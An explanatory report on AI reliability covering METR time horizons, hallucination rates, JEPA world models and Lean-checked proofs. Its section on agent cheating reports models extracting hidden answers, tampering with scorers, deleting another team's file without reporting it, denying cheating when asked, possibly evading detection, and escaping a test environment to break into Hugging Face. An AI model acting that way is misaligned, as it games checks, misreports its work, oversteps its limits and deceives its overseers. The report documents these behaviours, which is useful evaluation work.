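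The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent. The consistency formula partly supports this, because an agent with an average accuracy of *a* has a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues reply that models are far from perfect on realistic tests, and that researchers keep writing harder ones. This reply is good for benchmarks but weaker for tasks that stay the same. An airline's refund rules, for example, may hardly change for years, and an agent could apply them correctly almost every time while still failing the latest benchmark.

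The study used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra, so its finding of slow progress may not apply to the latest systems.

### Hallucination rates depend on the questions

An Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, found that unreliability was the most common worry about AI. This worry included hallucinations and the work of checking for them.

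A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions and on how often the model declines to answer. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but it also declined to answer most of the questions. Of those it answered, it got 57% wrong, compared with 79% for o4-mini, so most of the improvement came from declining more often. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, so a hospital cannot use either figure to estimate how often a model will misstate a dose when given the patient's notes.

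### How long a job an agent can finish

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them so that it knows how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty in human working time. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

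The 80% horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success four times out of five, is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for six models, using METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
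| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would like to know its 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks had a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would appear to fail 1% of the time.

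Extending the curve gives a rough estimate of the 99% horizon. At 80% success, (*t*/*h*)^*k* is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. If the 80% horizon is *r* times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about *r*^3.3 times shorter, since ln 99 / ln 4 is about 3.3. For Mythos Preview, *r* is 5.6 and the 50% horizon is 17.4 hours, so the 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes.

The true figure could be very different, because the estimate falls in a range where the simple curve is wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises across that range, from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks.

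The published horizons are uncertain too. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks behind these figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

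A 50% horizon also combines tasks that a model always gets right with tasks it always gets wrong. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, its consistency on those tasks would be at least 0.67, so an employer could learn which of those tasks to give it.

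METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier work, and their scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

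Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also added work that requires judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can appear to finish a job by cheating, which makes its ability and reliability hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

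The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

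According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. All of these systems are LLMs, so building on an LLM doesn't make a high rate of cheating unavoidable. The ranking doesn't show which differences in training or design account for the gap.

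The tracker's figure measures only cheating, so an agent that failed every task without cheating would get the best possible score, 0%. The average also doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or constantly in one, and an employer's own tasks may present different opportunities to cheat.

A low rate could also mean that cheating has become harder to detect. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an LLM to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the LLM may miss cases. METR said it could become more worried about serious misalignment if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they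 might have learned to evade detection.

Cheating has also done damage outside a test. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### The same error rate in two jobs

Suppose an airline's agent mishandles 1 request in 100. A clerk can check each request for $1 and catches 90% of the mistakes. Checking 100 requests costs $100 and prevents 0.9 mistakes on average.

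If the requests are seat changes and each mistake costs $20 to fix, the checks save $18, so the airline should let the agent work alone. If they are refunds and each mistake costs $2,000, the checks save $1,800, so the airline should keep the clerk. The error rate on refunds would have to fall below about 1 in 1,800 for checking every refund to cost more than it saves.

Some checks would be worthwhile even on seat changes if the agent's confidence better distinguished its mistakes from its correct actions. If the 10% of requests about which the agent was least confident contained 80% of its mistakes, checking only those would cost $10 and save $14.40.

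Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He bought a full-fare ticket, and a Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him damages. Rabanser and colleagues contrast such systems, which operate without human review, with coding assistants, which became popular despite their errors because programmers review the output before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable unsupervised.

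### Can LLMs become reliable enough?

The case for staying with LLMs rests mainly on METR's trend. Horizons are doubling about every 129 days in METR's current fit, according to Metavert, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the 99% horizon was three and a half minutes in April 2026, it would reach eight hours in late 2028, after about seven doublings. The 99.9% horizon would take about a year and a half longer. The starting figure is shaky, but the calculation shows how steady improvement could make a new paradigm unnecessary.

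Sceptics can accept this trend and still expect rare failures to rule out unattended use. A success rate of 99.9% means one failure in 1,000 tasks. The strictest level of an international standard for industrial safety systems, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Most failed office tasks aren't dangerous, but an agent with a 99.9% success rate that handles a million requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

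Employers may also respond to each improvement by assigning longer jobs. If they always choose jobs at the 80% horizon, the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, one in five will fail however long the horizon becomes. That failure rate would result from how employers chose to use the technology, and they could make the same choice with a successor to LLMs.

The trend is most convincing for short, repeated jobs whose results a program can check. If an employer keeps giving an agent the same job, newer models should fail at it less often. METR's horizons are of little use for predicting performance on work that depends on judgment. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to such work, because no program can quickly tell good work from bad. LLMs may therefore become reliable enough for many uses without being replaced, while other uses still need close checking.

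A new design would also have to catch up with LLMs that keep improving. If their horizons keep doubling every 129 days, a rival that matched Mythos Preview's horizons in April 2028 would have horizons about one-fiftieth as long as those of the best LLMs at the time.

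## World models and other learned alternatives

The optimistic argument works only if someone builds a system without the errors of LLMs. The most prominent candidate is the world model, which LeCun builds using a design called JEPA. JEPAs have controlled real robot arms and solved simulated mazes, though they still often fail at robotics tasks. Researchers have mostly tested whether JEPAs reach a physical goal, so there is little evidence of how reliably they would answer questions about drug doses or tax law.

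### How a JEPA works

In *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, Triggs (2026) gives the example of a robot picking up a cup from a cluttered table. The robot needs to locate the cup and predict what will happen when the gripper touches it, but it doesn't need to predict every reflection on the cup. A JEPA therefore predicts a summary of the next scene that leaves out such details.

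It does this with two networks. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation. The predictor takes the representation of the present scene and an action, and estimates the representation of the next scene. During training, the system also encodes what really happened next, and training adjusts both networks to bring the estimate closer to it. In slightly simplified form, the quantity that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives for training to minimise is

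‖P(E(*o*), *a*) − E(*o*′)‖² + λ·R(E)

Here *o* is the camera's current view, *a* is the action and *o*′ is the camera's next view. E is the encoder and P is the predictor, so the first term is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the real one, averaged over the training data. R is a penalty weighted by λ (lambda).

Without the penalty, the encoder could turn every image into the same list of numbers, and the predictor would always be exactly right without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse, and R prevents it by spreading out the representations of different scenes. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) use another method in *V-JEPA 2*, a model they built at Meta. They take the training targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights change more slowly.

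To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding. Suppose the encoding were a single number, the gripper's distance from a cup in centimetres, which is 20 now and 0 in the goal picture. If the predictor estimates 12 after a move to the left and 27 after a move to the right, the robot moves left, looks again and repeats. V-JEPA 2 uses 360,448 numbers for each video frame. Before every move, its planner evaluates 800 candidate actions, keeps the best and tries similar ones, for ten rounds.

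An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token and then picks one, whereas a JEPA's output means little to a person until another network translates it. Some world models do generate pictures, such as the one introduced in World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which can produce up to a minute of video from one or more images. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that predicting pixels emphasises unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

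JEPAs and LLMs are more alike than the rivalry between their supporters suggests. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), ordinary next-token training has the mathematical form of a JEPA in which the start of a text predicts its continuation.

### LeCun's programme

Dina reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Perception and movement are hard for machines, though easy for people, and much of what people know about them is never written down. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes his claim that LLMs "can't predict the consequences of their actions". He concedes that LLMs do well in coding and mathematics, where symbols can express the whole problem.

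His alternative, which he described in a 2022 paper, is an agent that predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses those with the lowest total penalty. Designers can include safety rules as penalties, such as a heavy one for touching a person. The agent would test every plan against these rules before moving, which is the best reason to expect a world model to be more reliable. But if the model wrongly predicts that a robot arm will miss someone's hand, the plan gets no penalty and the arm can hit the hand.

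LeCun's claim about consequences is too strong for today's LLMs. Many take in images and video as well as text, and Astra could not have done so well on ARC-AGI-3 without learning what its actions did in unfamiliar environments. But those environments exist only on a screen, so the result doesn't refute a narrower claim about robots and physical objects.

Investors have given LeCun a lot of money to test his ideas. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. IBM reports that its backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures, and that AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, raised $1 billion. In early June, Tech Times described AMI as having roughly a dozen people, no product and a research agenda that would take years.

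On its page *AMI Labs*, the investment firm Serena promises that the company's systems will plan "with an emphasis on safety and reliability", but customers can't yet check that promise. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that the companies in this field were still vague about their products, and that even some of their partners and suppliers didn't know exactly what they were working on. Begeek suspects the companies are hiding their plans from competitors.

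Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. 钛媒体's *李飞飞不等了*, a Chinese article about Li, also complains that people overuse the term. If Mitchell is right, the claim that AI needs a world model to become reliable is true by definition and gives no reason to think anyone can build one. The label covers both Atlas, which generates pictures, and V-JEPA 2, which was designed to avoid generating them. The objection has less force against JEPA itself, which has a definite training formula and published test results.

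### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Meta trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. It then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, and ran the system on arms in two labs that had supplied none of the training data. Each lab ran ten trials of each task. For comparison, the researchers tested Octo, a robot controller they had trained to imitate recorded movements. The table shows the average success rates for the two labs:

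| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did well for a system trained on so little robot data, but 20 trials per task are too few to measure reliability. With 16 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 58% to 92%.

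The robot also had help from the researchers. In the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and it switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of moves. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

JEPA's advantage in speed is much clearer. In one lab, Assran and colleagues planned actions with both V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. Cosmos also never completed a pick-and-place task.

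V-JEPA 2 also set a record for predicting what a person in a kitchen video would do one second later. The correct action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. Its accuracy fell when predicting further ahead.

### Errors over a long plan

LeCun criticises LLMs for compounding errors, and Assran and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of V-JEPA 2. They add that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of moves. With ten choices per move, there are 1,000 possible three-move plans and 10 billion possible ten-move plans.

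A robot can correct some errors by looking again after each move. In one reaching test, the action that V-JEPA 2 rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have, which a second move can fix. Looking again can't undo other errors, such as dropping a glass.

Another way to limit the build-up is to take fewer, larger steps. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, stacked several JEPAs so that the top one plans roughly, over long stretches of time, and each lower one fills in the detail. The team includes LeCun and others at AMI, so this is some of the best public evidence of what the company is working on. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal using camera images:

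| Levels of planning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 63% |

The three-level system used less computing power for planning than the single-level one. Part of the gain came from dividing the route into shorter stages. The rest came from the higher levels' representations, which kept the robot's position in the maze but not the pose of its legs, and so gave a better measure of progress towards a distant goal.

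More levels didn't always help. The three-level version did badly on Push-T, a task where the system pushes a T-shaped block into place. Zhang and colleagues think the recordings were too short, because the three-level version could use only 58% of the training examples available to the single-level one. They also tried a two-level version on videos of real robots, but only compared its planned paths with those of human operators. They name tests on a physical robot as a next step.

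Searching through more plans can introduce errors. Suppose a world model wrongly rates one bad plan in 1,000 as excellent. A planner that tries 8,000 mostly bad plans will find about eight of these, and it may choose one because of its high rating. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a network that proposes plans for an H-JEPA and keeps them close to movements in the training data, partly to reduce this risk. This makes planning faster and avoids some of the world model's errors, but it doesn't correct them, because the world model stays fixed.

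### When the surroundings change

Small changes in appearance can make a JEPA's plans fail. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, tested several world models on Push-T, a block-pushing task. LeWM, a small JEPA, succeeded 94% of the time under familiar conditions. In a separate robustness test, its success rate fell from 50.8% with nothing altered to 6% when the researchers changed the background colour and to 12% when they changed the block's shape. Some changes did not hurt some models. For example, PLDM, another JEPA, did as well as before when the object pushing the block had a new shape.

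These failures resemble those of the LLM agents that did worse when someone reworded a request, because in both cases a person would hardly notice the change. Replacing an LLM with one of the JEPAs that Maes and colleagues tested would therefore not remove this kind of error.

Maes and colleagues also found that the size of LeWM's prediction errors mostly didn't distinguish successful plans from failed ones, so someone monitoring those errors would have missed many failures. A standard JEPA predicts a single outcome and gives no indication of how uncertain that prediction is. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a version that can represent several possible futures, but so far only theory and toy experiments support it.

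In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) found much better results for JEPA. They paired encoders trained in different ways with the same kind of predictor and planner for a simulated robot arm. When they corrupted the images or hid parts of them, V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model, completed 83 of 180 episodes. VideoPrism, whose training included matching videos with text, completed 12, and VideoMAEv2, which had learned to reconstruct missing pixels, completed 1. The V-JEPA models also kept about nine-tenths of their success rate on a task the predictors had not been trained on.

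This is good evidence that predicting abstract representations can make a world model more robust than predicting pixels does. But V-JEPA 2.1 failed in more than half the episodes with damaged images. The study compared only video models, so it can't show whether a JEPA is more reliable than an LLM. The contrast with LeWM may be partly due to training data, since the V-JEPA encoders learned from large video collections and LeWM learned from recordings of the task itself. The two studies also changed the images in different ways.

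*Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports that predicting a whole future path at once, rather than step by step, made planning less sensitive to irrelevant visual changes in four simulated environments.

Because JEPA leaves out unpredictable detail, it can also lose detail that matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained a JEPA on robot videos from many different rooms, the encoder kept information about the room, which was easy to predict, but lost information about the robot arm. The resulting plans scored zero. The researchers fixed this by adding a training term that made the system infer the robot's action from two successive representations. They could do this because they knew the arm mattered. In a less familiar task, developers might not know which details the encoder had dropped until something went wrong.

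### Can a JEPA handle language?

Most of the errors that worry banks and hospitals are in text, and JEPA has a particular difficulty with text. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, attribute this to sentences often having several good continuations.

Suppose a message begins "The meeting is on", and Monday and Friday are equally likely to come next. An LLM can give each a probability of 50%. A standard JEPA must predict a single point. If the encoder represents Monday as −1 and Friday as +1, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which represents neither day. The average squared error is then 1, and a better predictor can't reduce it. The encoder can reduce it to zero by representing both days as the same number, but then the system can no longer tell Monday from Friday.

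Dinh and Vo tested this by training similar JEPAs on 100,000 images and 100,000 English sentences. The image version trained stably. In the text version, the representations of different sentences became nearly alike and were of little use for other tasks. This happened with five separate samples of sentences. The experiment was small and covered one basic recipe. Dinh and Vo don't rule out JEPAs for language that keep several possible continuations open.

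LLM-JEPA avoids the problem by keeping the LLM. Its developers still train the model to predict tokens, but they also train it to predict the representation of one version of some content from another version, such as the representation of a piece of code from its English description. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning on tests that included school mathematics and database queries. It also notes that the method needs data in matching pairs, and most text doesn't come that way.

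*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a related method that doesn't need such pairs. It trains a language model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In models with 1.3 billion weights, this raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Both methods are better ways to train an LLM, so their success would not mean that JEPA had replaced LLMs.

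None of these experiments tests whether a JEPA makes fewer false statements than an LLM. The closest is *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026), which added a memory of earlier training examples to LLM-JEPA. The new version did better than LLM-JEPA on several sets of questions, including NQ-Open, which asks for short factual answers. But both systems are LLMs with extra training, so the result doesn't show how a pure JEPA would do.

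A JEPA that only moves a robot arm makes no statements. To get V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, Assran and colleagues connected it to an LLM. The combined system scored 84.0% on one test and 76.9% on another, both records for its size. Because the LLM wrote the answers, the system could still hallucinate.

### Diffusion, energy-based and continually learning models

A diffusion language model starts with every word of a text missing and fills in many positions at once, over several rounds. Its main advantage is speed. Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model Google showed in May 2025, produced almost 1,500 tokens a second. In Google's own tests, it roughly matched a small conventional model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on several coding benchmarks, but it scored 40.4% on graduate-level science questions, compared with Flash-Lite's 56.5%.

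Filling in several words at once can cause errors. For example, a model that must name an American president might consider George Washington and Abraham Lincoln equally likely. If it chooses the first name and surname independently in the same round, it will write "George Lincoln" or "Abraham Washington" half the time. Using more rounds reduces this problem but makes the model slower. Diffusion models also learn to imitate the distribution of their training text, so the lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues proved can apply to them. Researchers can combine the approaches. For example, *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) adds a JEPA-style term to the training objective of a diffusion language model.

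Energy-based models could do more for reliability. They give a whole answer or plan a score, called its energy, which is lower when the parts fit together better. The system then searches for an answer with low energy, and it can search longer when the problem is hard. V-JEPA 2 already plans this way, using the distance between the predicted result and the goal as the energy. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) describes S-JEPA, which instead scores a whole sequence of actions without predicting each step in turn. This removes one way for errors to build up, but the plan with the lowest energy may still be a bad one, because the model learned its scores from data and they can be wrong.

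Systems that keep learning after deployment could become more robust. Developers usually fix an LLM's weights before releasing it, so anything it learns later has to go into its prompt or an external memory. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts some of its weights while in use. When the researchers changed how movement worked in a simulated maze, the version with fixed weights mispredicted the results of its actions and failed to reach the goal, but the adapting version recovered. The adapting version also performed better with blurred images, changed lighting and unfamiliar mazes.

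Learning in use also makes a system harder to approve, because its behaviour can change after testing. It could lose old skills while gaining new ones, or learn from misleading feedback. Robots are an unusually easy case for this kind of learning because they get feedback on each move almost at once. If a system gave bad tax advice, the mistake might not be found until an audit years later, and in most cases there would be no audit.

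## Systems that check answers with logic

World models change what generates an answer. The other main route to reliability keeps the neural network, often an LLM, and adds a component with exact rules that catches the network's mistakes or limits what it can do. Researchers call such combinations "neurosymbolic". In 2026 these systems produced some of LLMs' most dependable results. Those results were in mathematics, where, unlike in most other work, people can define exactly what counts as a correct answer.

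### Propose, check, revise

Usually, the LLM proposes an answer, a checker accepts it or rejects it with a reason, and the LLM uses the reason to try again. In mathematics the checker is often Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step.

Suppose the LLM has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and gives their sum as 2*mn*. Lean rejects the proof and reports the step it couldn't confirm, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*. The LLM changes the sum to 2(*m* + *n*), and Lean accepts the proof.

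A system with an exact checker can work even if its LLM is very unreliable. An LLM with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one correct proof in 100 attempts. Lean rejects the incorrect proofs, so the user can trust any that pass.

A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful, especially on hard problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and the checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, the first answer it passes is right with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 9%. These errors are a better reason to be cautious about using one LLM to check another than the Sikkas' operation counts are.

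A proof is also harder to fake than a test result. A program could pass ten sorting tests by storing the ten answers, but nobody could prove that it sorts every list. David Dalrymple, who ran a programme on mathematical guarantees at the British research funder ARIA, expects this to make proof checkers harder for AI models to cheat during training, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

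### When logic leads the search

Some systems rely mainly on logic. In AlphaGeometry, a symbolic engine starts with the facts of a geometry problem and uses its rules to derive everything it can. If this doesn't produce a proof, a neural network suggests an extra point or line, and the engine continues. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the network can suggest the midpoint of the third side. The engine can then show that the two halves of the triangle are congruent, so the angles are equal. A poor suggestion wastes time but can't introduce a false step into the proof, because the engine makes every deduction.

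This design narrows the range of problems a system can handle. One common type of logic solver accepts only questions written in a simple formal language. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, this makes such solvers predictable enough to run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service. Lean can express far more mathematics, but someone has to write the proofs, and LLMs have become good at that. An LLM can also attempt a legal memo, but the checker can check only the parts that someone has turned into exact rules.

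### The case for neurosymbolic AI

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit rules in addition to what they learn from examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that all ended in 0. When given 1111, it produced 1110, because it had a separate output for each digit and the last one had only been trained to give 0. A person would have recognised the rule "copy the input" and applied it to any digit.

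Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, wants networks to learn the rules themselves. In his "neurosymbolic cycle", developers partly train a network, extract rules from it, put them back and continue training. For example, a network might learn from pictures of blocks that when a red block is larger than a blue one, it must also be larger than any block smaller than the blue one. The extracted rule would also work for numbers and planets, and experts could inspect and correct it. D'Avila Garcez says such rules apply consistently over any number of steps, which would prevent the build-up of errors that LeCun attributes to LLMs.

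He also says that this approach "should create an AI that will never hallucinate". That goes too far, because correct reasoning from a false premise can still give a false answer. One of his examples is the rule that when it rains, everything outside is normally wet. A system that applied this rule to a bench in a bus shelter would probably be wrong. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, but the system would need information about them. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, also can't be derived from general rules. If developers extract a rule from a network that has learned something false, the system will apply the false rule consistently, although an expert may find a written rule easier to correct than millions of weights.

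d'Avila Garcez accepts that the approach is easiest in niche areas with clear rules, and that general models need more research on extracting them. His claim that LLM progress was levelling off, made after the release of GPT-5, has aged badly, since METR's time horizons have continued to double every few months. An LLM can also write a short program that copies any binary number, so it can follow an exact rule without storing it in its own weights. The strongest evidence for combining networks with logic now comes from LLMs that use a separate checker, with no extraction of rules at all.

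### Computer-checked mathematics in 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into checking it, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to translate the proof into Lean, a job that mathematicians expected to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days.

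Anthropic found that the agents at first lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab had helped to build. According to DAPLab (2026), Prove2Me organises a project as a tree of statements linked by proofs, so that many agents can work in parallel. It also describes each statement in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

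Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, mostly about what to prove first. The agents produced about six billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean. That is about 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof, so most of what they wrote is not in it.

In October the company Axiom Math completed a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, as well as many small errors. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which was true although its published proof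 was wrong (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

LLMs that often made mistakes therefore produced a more dependable proof than the one experts had published. This is the best evidence that reliable results don't require a new paradigm. Both projects could follow published proofs, but Lean checks new proofs in the same way, and Anthropic says that Claude often writes Lean while working on new results.

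### What a checked proof can miss

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they meant. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, but that statement would be false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

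People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited *n* to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a much easier proof, one that Fermat himself knew how to give.

Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, a library that human experts check carefully. Axiom's statement is harder to confirm because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

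A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it.

Bugs in the checking software are another risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracted a section of text. Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled program returned the whole text. Combining the two results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anyone can prove any statement from such a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. The false proof also relied on an extra assumption,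 which users could find by having Lean list the proof's assumptions. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions.

### A proved program that does harm

Mistakes in a specification, the precise statement of what a program must do, are more serious when the program's output affects people. Suppose a hospital uses a program to approve doses of paracetamol. Its specification says that for any weight *w* in kilograms, a dose must not exceed either 15*w* milligrams or 1,000 milligrams. The program approves the smaller of the two amounts. It is easy to prove that the program meets its specification, because the smaller of two numbers is never greater than either.

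For a patient who weighs 70 kg, the program approves 1,000 mg. If a nurse asks every two hours, it approves 12 doses in a day, or 12,000 mg. That is three times the usual adult daily maximum of 4,000 mg and could cause serious liver damage. The proof is still correct because the specification limited each dose but not the daily total.

The hospital can add a limit of 4,000 mg of paracetamol in any 24 hours and prove that the program obeys it. But if the patient also takes a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and nobody records it, the patient can still get too much. A better proof wouldn't prevent this, because the program would still have no record of the cold remedy.

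The program is still useful. If an LLM wrote the prescriptions, the first rule would block every order for 10,000 mg at once, but it would not stop the LLM from choosing the wrong drug.

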